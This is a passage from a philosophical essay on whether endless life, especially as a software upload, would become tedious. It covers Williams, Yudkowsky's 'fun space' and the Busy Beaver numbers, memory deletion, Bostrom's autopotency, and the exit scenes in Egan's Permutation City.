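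$$\frac{k}{1-m}$$

interests in total before the last one ends. With 20 interests and an $m$ of 0.9, that comes to 200. If $m$ is above 1, she has some chance of never running out, and the chance improves with the number of interests she starts with. The model is crude, because $m$ might fall as she got older. But it shows how small a difference in temperament could matter. Someone with an $m$ of 0.99 and someone with an $m$ of 1.01 would be hard to tell apart at 80, but over an endless life the first would run out and the second might not.

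### When the world changes

In *Reflections on Meaning and Immortality* (*Ergo*, 2021), Mitchell-Yellin argues that both sides have focused on the wrong thing. The argument starts from the difference between wanting something and valuing it. A woman can't sensibly go on wanting a watch that is already on her wrist, but she can go on valuing it. To value the watch is to think it good, to be glad or sorry at how it fares, to see reasons for these feelings, and to want to look after it. None of this ends when she gets the watch. If people live for what they value, then satisfaction is much less of a threat than Williams supposed.

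Mitchell-Yellin also thinks that desires alone cannot explain what has happened to Elina. If she has lost all her categorical desires, then she is no longer there to be bored, because on his reading of Williams a person stays the same person by keeping some of those desires. If she still has them but they no longer move her, something other than desire must explain why they once did. He suggests that she used to value the things she desires.

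The philosopher Cheshire Calhoun objects, much as Gorman does, that a thing may keep all its good qualities while a person loses the capacity to do anything with them. Mitchell-Yellin replies with examples of people who value something for almost their whole lives, such as a lifelong baseball fan, or a woman in her eighties, married since she was 18, who lies beside her dying husband and holds his hand. He adds that people can seem indifferent when they are only distracted. A tired father may not care about a scratch on his watch, but he will dig through the recycling if he thinks he has thrown it away. This explains passing boredom well, but it doesn't help much with tedium, since nobody has yet valued anything for longer than a human lifetime.

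According to Mitchell-Yellin, people should worry more about losing the things they value than about losing the ability to value them. If somebody melts down a watch, its owner can still cherish her memories of it, but she can no longer look after it. The same goes for a friendship after the friend dies, and for a beach after the sea has covered it. An immortal would live through many such losses.

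A designed world could prevent many losses. A simulated beach need not erode, an upload's favourite café could stay open for 10,000 years, and friends who were also uploads would not grow old. But the upload would depend on whoever ran the simulation, and they might delete the beach in a software update. The upload could also lose a friend who had a reliable exit and decided to use it. If the designers prevented this by removing her exit, her immortality would no longer be optional.

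A world without losses would also remove one reason to stay alive, which is to look after the things one values. Mitchell-Yellin considers an owner who learns from a trustworthy oracle that her watch will be safe forever. She may still value it, but she no longer has to stay alive to look after it. He treats this as an unusual case, but in a perfectly maintained simulation it would be true of nearly everything. The designers might do better to leave some things in the upload's care, such as a garden that would really die if the upload forgot to water it.

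### Fun space

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a version of the reply for minds that can live as software and improve themselves. He calls the set of activities that a mind could find new and worth doing its *fun space*. His *Complex Novelty* (2008) responds to a Greg Egan novel in which an upload called Peer, after writing operas and proving theorems, now carves table legs. Yudkowsky asks whether a mind that lived long enough would have nothing better left to do.

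He admits that learning uses up fun. Someone who solves a Rubik's Cube for the first time may discover that a fixed sequence of moves can swap a few pieces and leave the rest alone, or that some arrangements are impossible to reach. These ideas are deep because they apply to many other puzzles, but for the same reason the solver learns less from a second cube, or from a larger one with four squares to a side. A fast learner would therefore seem to run out of fun sooner than a slow one.

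Yudkowsky answers that learning also brings new problems within reach. A mind finds problems interesting when they are hard enough to be worth the effort but easy enough to make progress on. As the mind learns, some problems become too easy, while others go from impossible to merely very difficult. Someone who has solved the cube will find it easier to invent group theory, the branch of mathematics that studies symmetry. A chimpanzee can spend a lifetime on tasks that would bore a human, but it will never understand the cube. Yudkowsky infers that humans have a larger fun space than chimpanzees, and that a more intelligent mind would have a larger one still.

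Yudkowsky lets $N$ stand roughly for the size of a mind. The number of problems the mind can represent then grows as $2^N$, because each extra bit doubles the number of descriptions it can hold. Most of these problems are trivial, hopeless or repetitive, so he supposes that fun space grows only as $N^2$, which he calls a "ridiculously tiny rate".

| $N$ | Fun activities, $N^2$ | Representable problems, $2^N$ |
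|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,024 |
| 50 | 2,500 | about $10^{15}$ |
| 100 | 10,000 | about $10^{30}$ |

At $N = 50$, only about one problem in 450 billion is fun. Yudkowsky thinks there would still be more fun than anyone could handle, but that depends on $N$ being large. At one a day, the 2,500 fun problems at $N = 50$ would last less than seven years. If $N$ were a million, there would be a trillion fun problems, enough for 2.7 billion years.

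But for any fixed $N$, the number is finite. To have fun without end, the mind has to grow. When $N$ goes up by one, the number of fun activities goes up by

$$(N+1)^2 - N^2 = 2N + 1,$$

which is 101 at $N = 50$ and more at each later step. Yudkowsky accepts this, and expects that minds would usually move on to a higher level long before they had exhausted the one they were at. He regards having to leave so much behind as a little sad. The formula $N^2$ is his assumption, chosen to look pessimistic, and nobody has measured how fun space grows with the size of a mind.

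He also considers that fun space might fail to grow because there are only so many ideas as deep as those in the cube. Once a mind had had them all, it would be left with discoveries such as that 845 times 109 is 92,105. He replies that any list of the deep ideas known so far must be finite, so the fact that it is finite is no evidence that it is complete. This is correct, but it doesn't show that the list is incomplete either.

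Unlike Fischer, Yudkowsky counts experiences that teach the same lesson only once when he estimates how much there is to do. By that count, Lamont had already had most of the fun he could get from water by about the age of two. One commenter on the post objects that people enjoy making things without needing to learn from each one. Someone who accepts repeatable pleasures needs far less novelty than Yudkowsky does, and could live forever without becoming more intelligent.

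Another commenter raises a problem that would be particularly serious for uploads. If minds could copy insights directly from one another, nobody would need to work out anything that somebody else already knew. An upload could refuse the copy and solve the problem itself, but the commenter doubts that this would be a real achievement. Only problems that were new to everyone would then be satisfying, and there might not be enough of those unless people invented artificial ones. Many people enjoy crosswords, though, even when they could look up the answers.

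### Busy Beavers

Yudkowsky's best evidence for endless deep ideas comes from the Busy Beaver problem in computer science. A Turing machine is a simple idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, following a fixed table of rules. Some machines eventually stop, and others run forever. The Busy Beaver number for $n$ is the largest number of steps that a machine with $n$ internal states and two symbols, started on a blank tape, can take before it stops.

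No single program can compute all of these numbers. If one could, it would also be able to tell whether any given machine ever stops, by running the machine for the maximum number of steps and checking whether it was still going. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every machine. So any fixed method of analysing the machines must fail at some size, and someone who kept moving to larger machines would always need another idea. Yudkowsky takes this to suggest an infinite series of insights, none of which reduces to the ones before it.

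When he wrote, mathematicians had proved only the first four Busy Beaver numbers, which are 1, 6, 21 and 107, and believed the fifth to be 47,176,870. One of them, Allen Brady, had predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove it. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) have now proved it in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, and a computer has checked the full proof. They had to settle whether each of 181,385,789 machines stops.

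The sixth number is still unknown. Yudkowsky's lower bound of about $2.5 \times 10^{2879}$ is now far out of date. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that a contributor raised the bound twice within nine days in June 2025. Blanchard and colleagues put the sixth number at more than $2\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow5$ steps. That bound is the value of a tower of twos, each the exponent of the one below it. The tower's height is itself the value of a shorter tower of 65,536 twos.

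Computing power alone won't be enough to find the exact value, because according to the bbchallenge wiki's *BB(6)*, this requires solving a problem like the Collatz conjecture, an open question about what happens when you repeatedly halve a number if it is even, or triple it and add one if it is odd. Researchers are still making progress. The bbchallenge wiki's *TMBR* (2026), a monthly research bulletin, records a large fall in the number of unresolved six-state machines in February.

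The work on the fifth number gives Yudkowsky some support. Blanchard and colleagues found machines that nobody would have thought to design, including one that settles into a loop only after more than $10^{51}$ steps of apparent chaos. Whether a larger machine stops can also depend on a question that people already cared about. One machine with 25 states will stop only if Goldbach's conjecture, a claim about prime numbers that has been unproved since 1742, is false. Hundreds of people joined in, most contributors were not academics, and some went on to work on the sixth number.

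However, general methods dealt with nearly all the machines. Only 13, about one in 14 million, needed individual proofs. A mind that went through the machines one at a time would have been extremely bored between those 13.

Yudkowsky calls the illustration suggestive but "not conclusive". He warns that arguments resembling Kurt Gödel's proof that no formal system captures all of arithmetic are dangerous to use in a debate, and he uses them only as a loose analogy. Continuing to find the answers would also take infinite time, which the universe may not provide. He expects some readers to reply that a life spent on slightly larger Turing machines does not sound like an endless adventure. The mathematics shows that there will always be something new to understand, but not that it will always be worth understanding or that any particular person will want to understand it.

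### Which minds, and which information?

Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2016), in *Artificial Fun*, try to state the question precisely. They represent every possible mind and every possible piece of information as a string of symbols, and define a function

$$\text{fun}(x, y)$$

which is true if mind $x$ has fun in turning information $y$ into knowledge, and false otherwise. The mind must first be able to understand the information. Then either the information must be new to it, which they call "novelty fun", or it must enjoy the process of working it out, which they call "process fun".

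A biologist who finds a new beetle by her usual methods has novelty fun. The mathematician Leonhard Euler already knew from Euclid that there are infinitely many primes, but he could still have process fun finding a different proof. Watching a 3D film for the first time offers both kinds, and washing the dishes normally offers neither. For uploads, Ziesche and Yampolskiy borrow an idea from the researcher Richard Loosemore, who imagines moving a mind into a series of different bodies, such as one that can swim in the atmosphere of Jupiter.

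The function gives a table with a row for each mind and a column for each piece of information. Fun space as a whole is infinite if the table contains infinitely many true entries. A particular mind $x$ has endless fun available if its own row does:

$$|\{y : \text{fun}(x, y) = \text{true}\}| = \infty$$

Ziesche and Yampolskiy say they cannot prove that the table as a whole, or every human row in it, has infinitely many true entries, and they think some human rows almost certainly do not. They argue that there are infinitely many pieces of information, but a row can be infinitely long and still contain only a few true entries. They still conclude that longer-lived and enhanced minds will have no shortage of fun, which their argument does not show.

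Their definition also leaves out what Williams was worried about. Read literally, it counts any information as fun if the mind can understand it and has not met it before. A page of random digits or a stranger's tax return would qualify. Ziesche and Yampolskiy know that many new things are boring, and they stress that whether something is fun depends on the mind as well as the information. But they don't say what makes something new interesting to one mind and boring to another. Gorman's opera-goer can follow the plot, and she may never have heard this particular opera before. If it is new to her, the definition wrongly counts it as fun even when it bores her.

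The table also treats the mind as fixed. An upload's stored state is a string of symbols, but every experience changes it. After the upload reads a novel, its state corresponds to a different row, in which that novel may no longer be fun and a more difficult one may have become so. To find out whether the upload could stay interested forever, one would have to follow it from row to row and see whether it ever reached a row with nothing left that it could enjoy. If it did, the designers could add columns by enlarging the simulation, but the upload would stay bored unless something changed the upload itself.

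## Changing the mind so that it does not tire

Minds change even without deliberate effort. A woman of 60 seldom wants exactly what she wanted at 20, and she has forgotten most of the films she saw then, so she could enjoy many of them again. Given enough time, changing desires and forgetting might keep a person interested without any special technology. With an upload, someone could also alter its capacity for boredom directly.

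### Growing into different desires

Variety does little for a person it doesn't change. Williams thought that if Elina's experiences kept varying while her character stayed fixed, they could not really be affecting her. The lecture notes *Is immortality desirable?* quote him as saying that she would have to be "detached and withdrawn". The natural remedy is to let experience change her. But her later life must then meet his character condition, which requires it to satisfy something she wants now.

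Pereira and Timmerman retell a case by the philosopher Jeff McMahan that seems to support Williams. A 20-year-old has an illness that will kill her within five years. A new treatment would give her about sixty more years, which she can safely predict would be happy, but it would also radically change her personality. She would hate the sports she now likes, love the music she now despises, and lose touch with her closest friends while making new ones among people who irritate her today. Pereira and Timmerman expect most people to hesitate over this cure or reject it. If rejecting it is reasonable, a person can have more reason to stay recognisably herself than to gain 55 happy years.

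The philosopher Ben Bradley disagrees with this common reaction. He argues that if the woman is the same person after the treatment, her happy years are good for her, however much her tastes have changed. Some of the reluctance may also come from concern for the friends who love her, whom she would be dropping, rather than for her own good. A group of uploads could avoid abandoning one another by changing together, and the choice then looks less repellent, though still strange.

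The cure also works all at once, which an endless life need not do. Sophie-Grace Chappell compares a person's projects to the threads in a rope, where each thread is short but they overlap, so the rope can be any length. Suppose that a woman always has 20 projects, that each lasts 100 years, and that she starts a new one every five years. The share of her present projects that she will still have after $d$ years is

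$$1 - \frac{d}{100} \quad \text{for } d \le 100.$$

In Chappell's example, a person has kept 95 per cent of her projects after five years, half after 50 years, and none after a century. Yet each stage of her life is continuous with the one just before it. Chappell concludes that a 30-year-old has reason to care about herself at 1,000, because that future and its projects will be hers.

It isn't obvious that this reason comes from anything she wants at 30. The rope clearly gives her a reason, at every age, to go on for a while longer. She could live forever on reasons of that kind without ever having a reason to want eternity. Williams concludes only that she has no reason *now* to live beyond a certain date, which is compatible with her being glad to be alive on every day after it. Reasons to go on for a while longer would be enough for an upload that could decide century by century, but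 not for someone who had to decide once, for all time.

Marya Schechtman answers that a person can be "robbed of her identity slowly as well as quickly". Pereira and Timmerman suggest imagining that you will gradually become a political extremist, or obsessed with golf. They also cite Derek Parfit's example of a young Russian nobleman who gives to the poor and fears that he will become a greedy capitalist. They add that "robbed" is a loaded word, because it suggests that somebody else changes the person against her will, whereas people often welcome such changes.

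The nobleman would be just as alarmed if the change took a week as if it took 40 years, because he fears the person he will become. He would probably not mind becoming kinder and developing a taste for opera at either speed. So the pace of a change seems to matter less than its direction, and an endless life contains many opportunities to change for the worse. Pace would still matter to other people. An upload running at 1,000 times human speed could live through 40 years of gradual change in about a fortnight, and a sister who visited it twice a month would find it as changed each time as if it had taken McMahan's cure.

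David Benatar objects that Williams's argument proves too much. A small child has hardly any of the desires she will have as an adult. One of the two authors, Pereira or Timmerman, wanted as a boy to play professional football and had no idea what a philosopher did, so news of his future career would have seemed weird and even alienating. If a person has no reason to live on into a life that doesn't fit her present aims, the boy seems to have had no reason to grow up, which is absurd. And if a child has reason to live on through a complete change of desires, a woman in her thirties would seem to have reason to live another 300 years, and then another 300.

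Pereira and Timmerman consider two responses open to Williams's defenders. They could say that an alien future counts against living on only if the life is immortal, but this looks like a rule made up to save the argument. Or they could weaken the conclusion, so that a person whose old desires have run out may reasonably go on or stop. Pereira and Timmerman reply that a child with a good life ahead surely has a positive reason to live it. Under the weaker conclusion, people could also reasonably prefer immortality, which Williams wanted to deny.

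A defender might do better to point out that children do want to grow up, to be like their older sisters and find out what adults do, and that even a surprising adult life satisfies those vague aims. But adults can also have vague aims, such as seeing what happens next or becoming wiser, that a very different future self could satisfy. Williams doubted that such general desires could matter much, but if they can sustain a child through adolescence, they might also sustain an adult for a century.

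None of this helps a person whose desires stop changing. Elina doesn't seem to have developed at all in her three centuries on the elixir. An upload of an 80-year-old woman who is set in her ways would presumably begin just as set in them.

### Forgetting

A person who has run out of new interests might be able to return to old ones. Christopher Belshaw observes that he would be bored at his twentieth *Hamlet* largely because he would remember the other nineteen. He sees no reason to assume that immortals would have better memories than we do. Someone who loved novels could forget the plots over the centuries and keep rereading the same books forever.

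The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel illustrates the extreme case with the ornamental carp in a story by Neil Gaiman. Their memories last about thirty seconds, so every lap of the pool surprises them and they keep meeting old companions as strangers. (Real goldfish remember for much longer.) Schwitzgebel thinks that anyone who imagines living forever as a human being is already imagining something like this, because a brain of some 80 billion neurons can hold only so much. In an endless life, a person would eventually have to forget almost everything, though she could keep her personality and a few central memories throughout. He is unsure whether it would be better to have a great variety of experiences before they repeated or a single superb one repeated forever.

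Other philosophers accept that such a life would not be boring and still find it appalling. Roy Perrett calls it "nauseating". Someone who keeps forgetting her progress towards a goal can make no progress over her life as a whole, because in endless time she either never reaches the goal or has already reached it infinitely often. Pereira and Timmerman associate David Blumenfeld with a similar complaint, that nothing importantly new would happen in such a life, even if something new always seemed to be happening.

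Perrett's argument is strong against goals that a person wants to reach once and for all, such as becoming a grandmaster, which would be a strange thing to achieve 400 times. It is weaker against activities whose value doesn't depend on novelty. A nurse who had forgotten the thousands of people she had comforted would still have comforted them, and the next patient would need her just as much. Having had many dinners with a friend doesn't make the next one much less valuable either. A person who lived forever by forgetting might therefore have a good life without making lasting progress.

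Some desires do require that a thing really be new. Aaron Smuts suggests that over infinite time everyone would forget who had discovered calculus, so anyone could have the experience of discovering it first. He means this as an objection to immortality, since nobody would then have a reason to hurry. Pereira and Timmerman reply that having the experience of being first is different from being first. A mathematician who wanted to actually be first would feel cheated if she found her own proof in an old notebook.

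Gorman raises the more practical difficulty that people may not forget the right things. People don't simply lose their oldest memories first. Most remember the day they left school but have no idea what they did ten days later. Someone who had exhausted everything that interested her about chess might forget the openings but keep the insights that made the game absorbing. After thousands of years, she might even have become better at retaining what she valued most.

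Gorman imagines a patient who can no longer find anything to enjoy, to test whether forgetting would be welcome if it did work. Her therapist can offer only a pill that erases part of her memory so that she can enjoy her old pursuits again. Anyone disturbed by this offer has reason to worry that a life of rediscovered pursuits would come to feel futile, and that feeling could itself stop her from taking an interest. Gorman accepts that people differ, since some reread Harry Potter whenever their memory of it begins to fade and others can't see the point.

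A second pill would also erase her knowledge that she had erased anything. She would then have nothing to find futile, but Gorman thinks that so large a break in her mental life would threaten her identity, and the person who survived might not be her. Whether it would depends on how much the pill erases. If it removed 30 years of chess but left her marriage, her friends and her sense of humour in place, most of the threads in Chappell's rope would remain intact. She could also space the treatments so that no two pursuits disappeared in the same century. Even if she clearly survived, she would be wrong about her own past, and anyone who told her the truth could bring the futility back.

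### Fading and deletion in an upload

A faithful emulation of a human brain would forget as a human brain does, unless its designers treated forgetting as a defect and fixed it. An upload could also have particular memories deleted. These two remedies for boredom differ most over a very long time.

Suppose, to simplify, that half of what a reader remembers of a novel fades every ten years, and that the novel is fresh again when only one per cent is left. That takes

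$$10 \times \log_2 100 \approx 66 \text{ years.}$$

At a novel a week, about 3,450 novels would last her forever. But people remember a thing better each time they return to it. If every rereading made the wait before the next one only a tenth longer, the wait after 50 rereadings would be about 7,800 years, and she would need some 400,000 novels to fill it. Her finite brain would limit how long the waits could grow, but her favourite books would take longest to become readable again. Deleting her memories of a book avoids this, because it can return her to the same starting point every time.

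Deletion is also difficult because memories overlap. Suppose a woman met her husband in the queue for a play and has had her memory of the play deleted so that she can see it fresh. Either her memory of their meeting now has a gap, or someone must also remove part of that memory, along with her memories of the jokes the couple have made about the play since. Natural fading is gentler, because she would usually forget the details of the plot but remember that the play was good and who was with her.

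However, an operator could store the reader's memories of centuries of chess instead of destroying them, and put them back whenever she wanted. Losing them would then be less like a partial death and more like leaving papers in an attic. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* of Nick Bostrom's book on utopia proposes something similar on a larger scale, in which a bored immortal might spend a century as Napoleon with little or no memory of any previous existence. If her earlier memories came back at the end, the century would be a long break from her own life. Otherwise, it is unclear why she should look forward to it as something that will happen to her.

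An upload that keeps a record of what it has deleted can check how many times it has learned chess, though it may be better not to check if Gorman is right about futility.

### Editing out boredom

Both remedies so far try to keep a person from getting bored but leave her able to. The philosopher David Pearce hopes to make boredom neurochemically impossible. The tendency to get bored does seem to be contingent. Its strength varies widely among humans, and nothing in the idea of a conscious mind requires it. If that is right, endless life is tedious because of the kind of brain humans have, and someone who could redesign that brain could remove the tedium.

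Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) considers what people would do in a "solved world", where technology has dealt with every practical problem and human nature has become "fully malleable". He calls the power to change one's own mental states at will *autopotency*. According to Alexander's review, this power limits how bad utopia could be, because anyone who could find nothing better to do could walk through the woods at sunrise feeling what Einstein felt when he first glimpsed relativity, then feel a different blend of joys in the afternoon. They could even give themselves a sense of deep meaning in the same way.

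The remaining problem is whether such feelings would be appropriate. Bostrom distinguishes boredom, a state of mind, from boringness, a feature of what a person is doing. Autopotency could abolish boredom, but a dull life would still be dull even if the person living it was enthralled.

His example is Peer, an upload in Egan's *Permutation City* (1994) who carves table legs. Peer has made 162,329 of them and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. His passion comes from a program he calls his exoself, which controls his mind, rather than from any depths he has discovered in woodwork. He has set the program to give him a new passion at random intervals, and the current one is for table legs.

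Many readers pity Peer even though he isn't suffering, nobody has deceived him about the table legs, and he chose to live like this. The pity is better explained by the fact that nothing he learns about table legs can end his passion for them than by the passion's cause, which had nothing to do with their merits. Most people's interests also begin in accidents of family and schooling, but they remain open to correction. A carpenter who loves her work may find after a few years that it is repetitive, or meet someone who shows her something better. Only the exoself can change Peer's mind, and it does so without his input.

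Most people seem to think some activities deserve more interest than others, though it may be hard to say why. Parents choosing a child's temperament, for example, would hardly think a passion for table legs as good as a passion for mathematics, even if both guaranteed the same enjoyment. This conflicts with the view that being boring is only a tendency to bore people, so that if table legs fascinate Peer, they are fascinating to him and there is nothing more to say. Defenders of that view could point out that outsiders often think a hobby dull because they can't see what its enthusiasts see.

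Bostrom is less critical of repetition than the example of Peer might suggest. In a passage that Alexander quotes, Bostrom says that the 162,330th cup of tea, which someone might drink on her 200th birthday, may be worth as much as one she drank a century earlier. He presumably chose the number because it is one more than Peer's total of table legs. He also compares a life that can no longer develop to a kaleidoscope, which follows fixed rules but keeps producing new patterns.

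Bostrom also thinks that pleasure and beauty might compensate for a loss of meaning. Hammerton (2024), in a review of *Deep Utopia*, objects that this needs an account of how much each is worth, which Bostrom doesn't defend. Hammerton raises a related problem about learning. In Bostrom's world, artificial intelligence could put new knowledge and skills straight into a person's brain, so no one would need to study. An upload that used this to avoid the dull parts of learning Japanese would also miss the parts that might have kept it interested for years.

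### What Peer loses

Williams thought of boredom as a kind of perception. He anticipated the proposal to remove it and held that this would only make an immortal less aware of his circumstances. Boredom can be a sign that someone hasn't noticed or understood enough, but so can a lack of boredom. One could keep an immortal man content at every moment by removing whatever would remind him of other times and possibilities.

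Peer does almost exactly this to himself in another episode of Egan's novel. He has lost Kate, the woman he loves, and to heal the pain he designs a loop of fifteen subjective minutes in which he climbs down the outside of a skyscraper. The clouds don't move, every storey is identical, and the ground never gets closer. Software has worked out a series of changes to his mood and memory that returns him to exactly his starting state at the end of each circuit. He vaguely remembers having done this before, but he has impaired his short-term memory so that he can't dwell on it. He has also hidden from himself whether the loop will ever stop. He feels more tranquil than he ever has.

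The loop removes tedium by removing nearly everything that made the life long. Peer reflects that a thousand circuits would be no different to him from one, so he might as well have run the loop once and shut himself down. A person who wanted to live forever would be unlikely to be satisfied with a quarter of an hour, however pleasant. Making table legs is better in this respect, because Peer can at least count them and look forward to the next.

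Thomas, another of Egan's uploads, will edit his mood but not what he regards as his character, a distinction Peer doesn't make. Thomas killed a woman named Anna when he was young, and the guilt has tormented him ever since. He could edit his memories and rewrite his personality, but he thinks this would amount to dying and letting someone else inherit part of him. He then uses a simulated drinks cabinet to make himself confident and optimistic. *Attempting Immortality* (Farnell, 2000) uses as an epigraph a question from the novel about where the line lies between radical self-transformation and death. Removing boredom could fall on either side of that line. Someone who no longer minds waiting for a bus has lost very little, but Peer's edits determine what he lives for.

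Williams's reply also assumes that boredom accurately reflects how little there is to interest a person. Gorman's account of passing boredom shows that it often doesn't. A woman with severe depression may find nothing interesting in a world that would delight her if she were well. Editing out her boredom would correct a mistake and give her a richer awareness of her surroundings. Williams's objection applies only when the boredom is accurate.

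Even then, an editor could improve what people are able to notice instead of changing their boredom directly. Alexander's review suggests that utopians could give people the critical refinement of the literary critic Harold Bloom so that they could spend eternity on the great books. The person in Gorman's example wants to share her grandmother's love of opera and can't. If an edit gave her an ear for it, she would stop being bored because she could now find something in the music to engage with. The edit would also satisfy the character condition, because she already wants to love opera, whereas Peer's passion for table legs satisfies only his earlier wish to be occupied.

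Bostrom considers a further edit, in which a mind that has got everything it can from the available art adjusts its standard of what is interesting so that ever finer differences between works count as new. Connoisseurs do this up to a point, and a trained listener does hear more in a string quartet. But someone could keep going until a single brushstroke was enough to make two paintings count as different, and that person would be hard to distinguish from Peer.

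### Is boredom worth keeping?

Yudkowsky's answer to tedium is to enlarge a mind's fun space, but he thinks that people should want to keep boredom. He ranks it with sympathy and consciousness as one of the few human qualities without which the future would lose most of its value. He imagines aliens without human boredom. They might find the most exciting level of the most exciting video game and play it over and over until the end of time. Or their boredom might be so easily satisfied that a slightly different shade of pixel would make the level seem new. Humans who visited either civilisation would find little of value in it.

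Yudkowsky argues that not every intelligent being would need something like boredom, even though it would have to try new things to find better ones. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would experiment with methods while there was still much to gain, then use the best one it knew forever without wanting a change. Evolution may have given humans boredom because exploring was useful, but they now value novelty for its own sake. On this view, an upload that deleted its boredom would lose one of the things it cares about, along with a useful signal.

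The signal would also be unusually useful in an endless life. Yudkowsky wonders whether people become more tolerant of repetition with age because they have less time left to benefit from new discoveries. An immortal's remaining time never gets shorter, so one who found an activity even slightly better than making table legs could enjoy the improvement forever. Peer has switched off the feeling that might have made him look for one.

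Yudkowsky objects to abolishing boredom, but he doesn't want to be bored by everything that repeats. Nobody would be better off for tiring of breathing, thinking or caring about other people. He suggests that the lowest-level processes and the highest-level values should be exempt from boredom, and that novelty matters in between. He imagines a conscious chess program that finds every game different until it gains access to its own code and can watch the same routine sort the same kind of list at every move. It might never enjoy chess again. An upload could in principle inspect itself in the same way, and Yudkowsky thinks it could reasonably edit itself so as not to be bored by what it saw.

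The economist Robin Hanson doubts that Yudkowsky is describing human beings in general. Hanson says that plenty of people seem happy to keep winning in the same way year after year, as long as it brings them money, sex and status, and that when they want something new, such as this year's car, they want it to impress others rather than to learn anything. Yudkowsky answers that these lives look repetitive only from a distance. He asks whether the same people eat the same food every day, or see the same film every time they go to the cinema.

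Both could be partly right, since someone can need a varied diet without needing new insights. The disagreement affects how much editing an upload would require. If Hanson is right about most people, they could go on for a long time with the minds they have, and people like Yudkowsky are the ones who should worry. But the people Hanson describes have been winning for a few decades at most. Nobody knows how they would feel after winning for a thousand years, particularly in a simulation where everyone could have the car.

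### Who does the editing

An upload has autopotency only if the machine's operator gives it access to the relevant data, and an operator who can do that can also alter the upload's mind without asking. The floor of engineered bliss that Bostrom describes would then depend on the operator's goodwill, since the same controls could produce misery.

The operator of a digital afterlife would often have a motive to alter residents' minds so that they don't get bored. Suppose a million uploads live in a simulated resort and are growing tired of it. The operator could build new cities and invent new pursuits at great expense, or, for almost nothing, adjust a setting that makes every resident less prone to boredom. Both approaches would produce the same results on a satisfaction survey.

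The cheap method has the merit of relieving real suffering. Whether it also hides a legitimate complaint depends on whether anyone could have improved the resort. A doctor who gives morphine to a man with appendicitis and sends him home has concealed a condition that needed treatment, but the same dose may be the kindest thing for a man dying of cancer. If the residents were bored because the company had stopped adding to their world, the edit would resemble the first case. If they had exhausted everything that any world could offer them, complaining could achieve little, and relief might be all that anyone could give. Even then, some might have preferred to leave, and an edit that also removed that wish would take away an objection the company ought to hear.

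Asking the residents afterwards whether they minded would be no use, since the edit would determine what they said. Maria faces a milder form of this problem in Egan's novel. She wakes as an upload in a world she believes Paul Durham controls, and he offers to prove that the world is what he says it is by letting her run a program of her own. She refuses to be convinced, because he could make any machine in the room display any result he liked. She can still be suspicious, but an operator who had edited her mind could have removed that suspicion too.

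One way to check would be to restore a resident from a backup made before the edit, let her live in the resort for a while, and ask her what she thought of it. This would be more informative than the survey, but it would mean making a conscious person endure the tedium to measure it. She would also need a way to speak to outsiders the company didn't control.

Consent in advance would help more. Before uploading, a person could allow the operator to relieve her misery but forbid it to alter her judgement of her circumstances or her memory of having complained. Boredom seems to include both an unpleasant feeling and the thought that nothing here is worth doing. Nobody yet knows how to remove the feeling without changing the thought, but if an operator could, a resident could feel well and still report that the resort was dull.

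## A way out as the condition of endless life

An upload that found its afterlife dull, and did not want to be edited to enjoy it, might want to leave. Elina Makropulos could leave by refusing another dose of the elixir. She may have died too late, as Hauskeller would say, but she did not have to stay bored forever. Her story is therefore a poor guide to an immortality that a person cannot give up.

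Some philosophers think this difference matters more than anything else about endless life. They consider the risk of tedium acceptable if the person can leave when it comes.

### Who wants a way out

Reason's *Do You Really Want to Live Forever?*, a review of an earlier book by the philosopher Stephen Cave, begins with an imaginary offer. You would stay young and healthy forever and could have every future improvement to your mind and body, but you could never choose to die. Cave thinks accepting would be a bad idea.

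Cave and Fischer (2023) take opposite sides in *Should You Choose to Live Forever?*, but both would probably refuse an endless life they could never leave. According to a summary of the book, Cave holds that true immortality, which means never being able to die, would be undeniably bad, and that a greatly extended life would probably be bad too. Fischer defends only the extended life, and only in the right circumstances.

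Fischer asks you to imagine that your life is going well and someone offers you another week. You would probably accept. If you can reasonably expect to give the same answer every week, you can reasonably expect to want a very long life. This argument suits optional immortality because each choice covers only one week. It gives no reason to accept all the weeks at once, since someone might accept 50,000 of them and then want to stop.

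David Benatar, who is generally pessimistic about human life, allows in *The Human Predicament* (2017) that immortality would be bad in many circumstances. But he thinks that having the option of it could be good, and that lacking this option is part of what is wrong with the human condition. He also thinks that death is bad even for someone whose life is bad. If he is right, an exit would limit the harm of tedium, but a bored upload who took it would still be choosing the lesser of two evils.

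Supporters of life extension often want a way out as well. An article in Discover argues that they are fighting ageing, not death, and that people will need the option to end their lives because medicine that lengthens youth would probably also lengthen the frail years at the end. *The right to die and the right to live*, an essay on the life-extension site Lifespan.io, defends euthanasia for people with no hope of relief, on the ground that a person's life is her own. An upload would have no frail years, so it would need some other reason to end its life, such as boredom.

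Many people would be uneasy about this way out. According to an essay from the University of Colorado Boulder (2026), most of us accept two competing instructions, to accept mortality and not to choose death. The essay tentatively attributes objections to assisted dying mainly to the assumption that death should come when it will, and only secondarily to fear of murderous doctors or relatives. An upload with good backups could not follow both instructions, because it would die only if it chose to.

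### Paul Durham's parachute

Egan opens *Permutation City* with a failed attempt to exit. Paul Durham wakes in June 2045 and realises he is an upload that the original Durham made for his own research. His first clear thought is that he doesn't want to be there. He finds the emergency menu, several layers down, and selects a cartoon figure hanging from a parachute. When prompted, he confirms that he is absolutely sure, and a parachute appears in a red metal box.

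When the uploaded Durham pulls the release lever, it comes away in his hand. Inside the pack is a note from the original Durham, who has paid someone to disable the exit because he couldn't afford another scan. Four earlier uploads had shut themselves down within fifteen subjective minutes.

In the novel, 98 per cent of uploads are of people who were very old or terminally ill, and 15 per cent of these decide, usually within hours, that they can't live this way. Every young and healthy person who has tried it has left. If the young and healthy make up the remaining 2 per cent, about one upload in six leaves. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how someone may want a way out on the first day, long before boredom could set in.

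All uploads in Egan's world must have an exit because a technical software standard requires it, not because anyone was thinking of their rights. Durham would never have agreed to the scan without one, since he told himself that he could always end the life if it was bad enough. When the original Durham removed the exit, he took away one of the terms they had both agreed to. He could not have done this to a stranger, and he excuses it as a kind of self-control. But self-control restricts the person who exercises it, as when a man locks his own drinks cabinet, and the original Durham goes on living in his apartment while somebody else is locked in.

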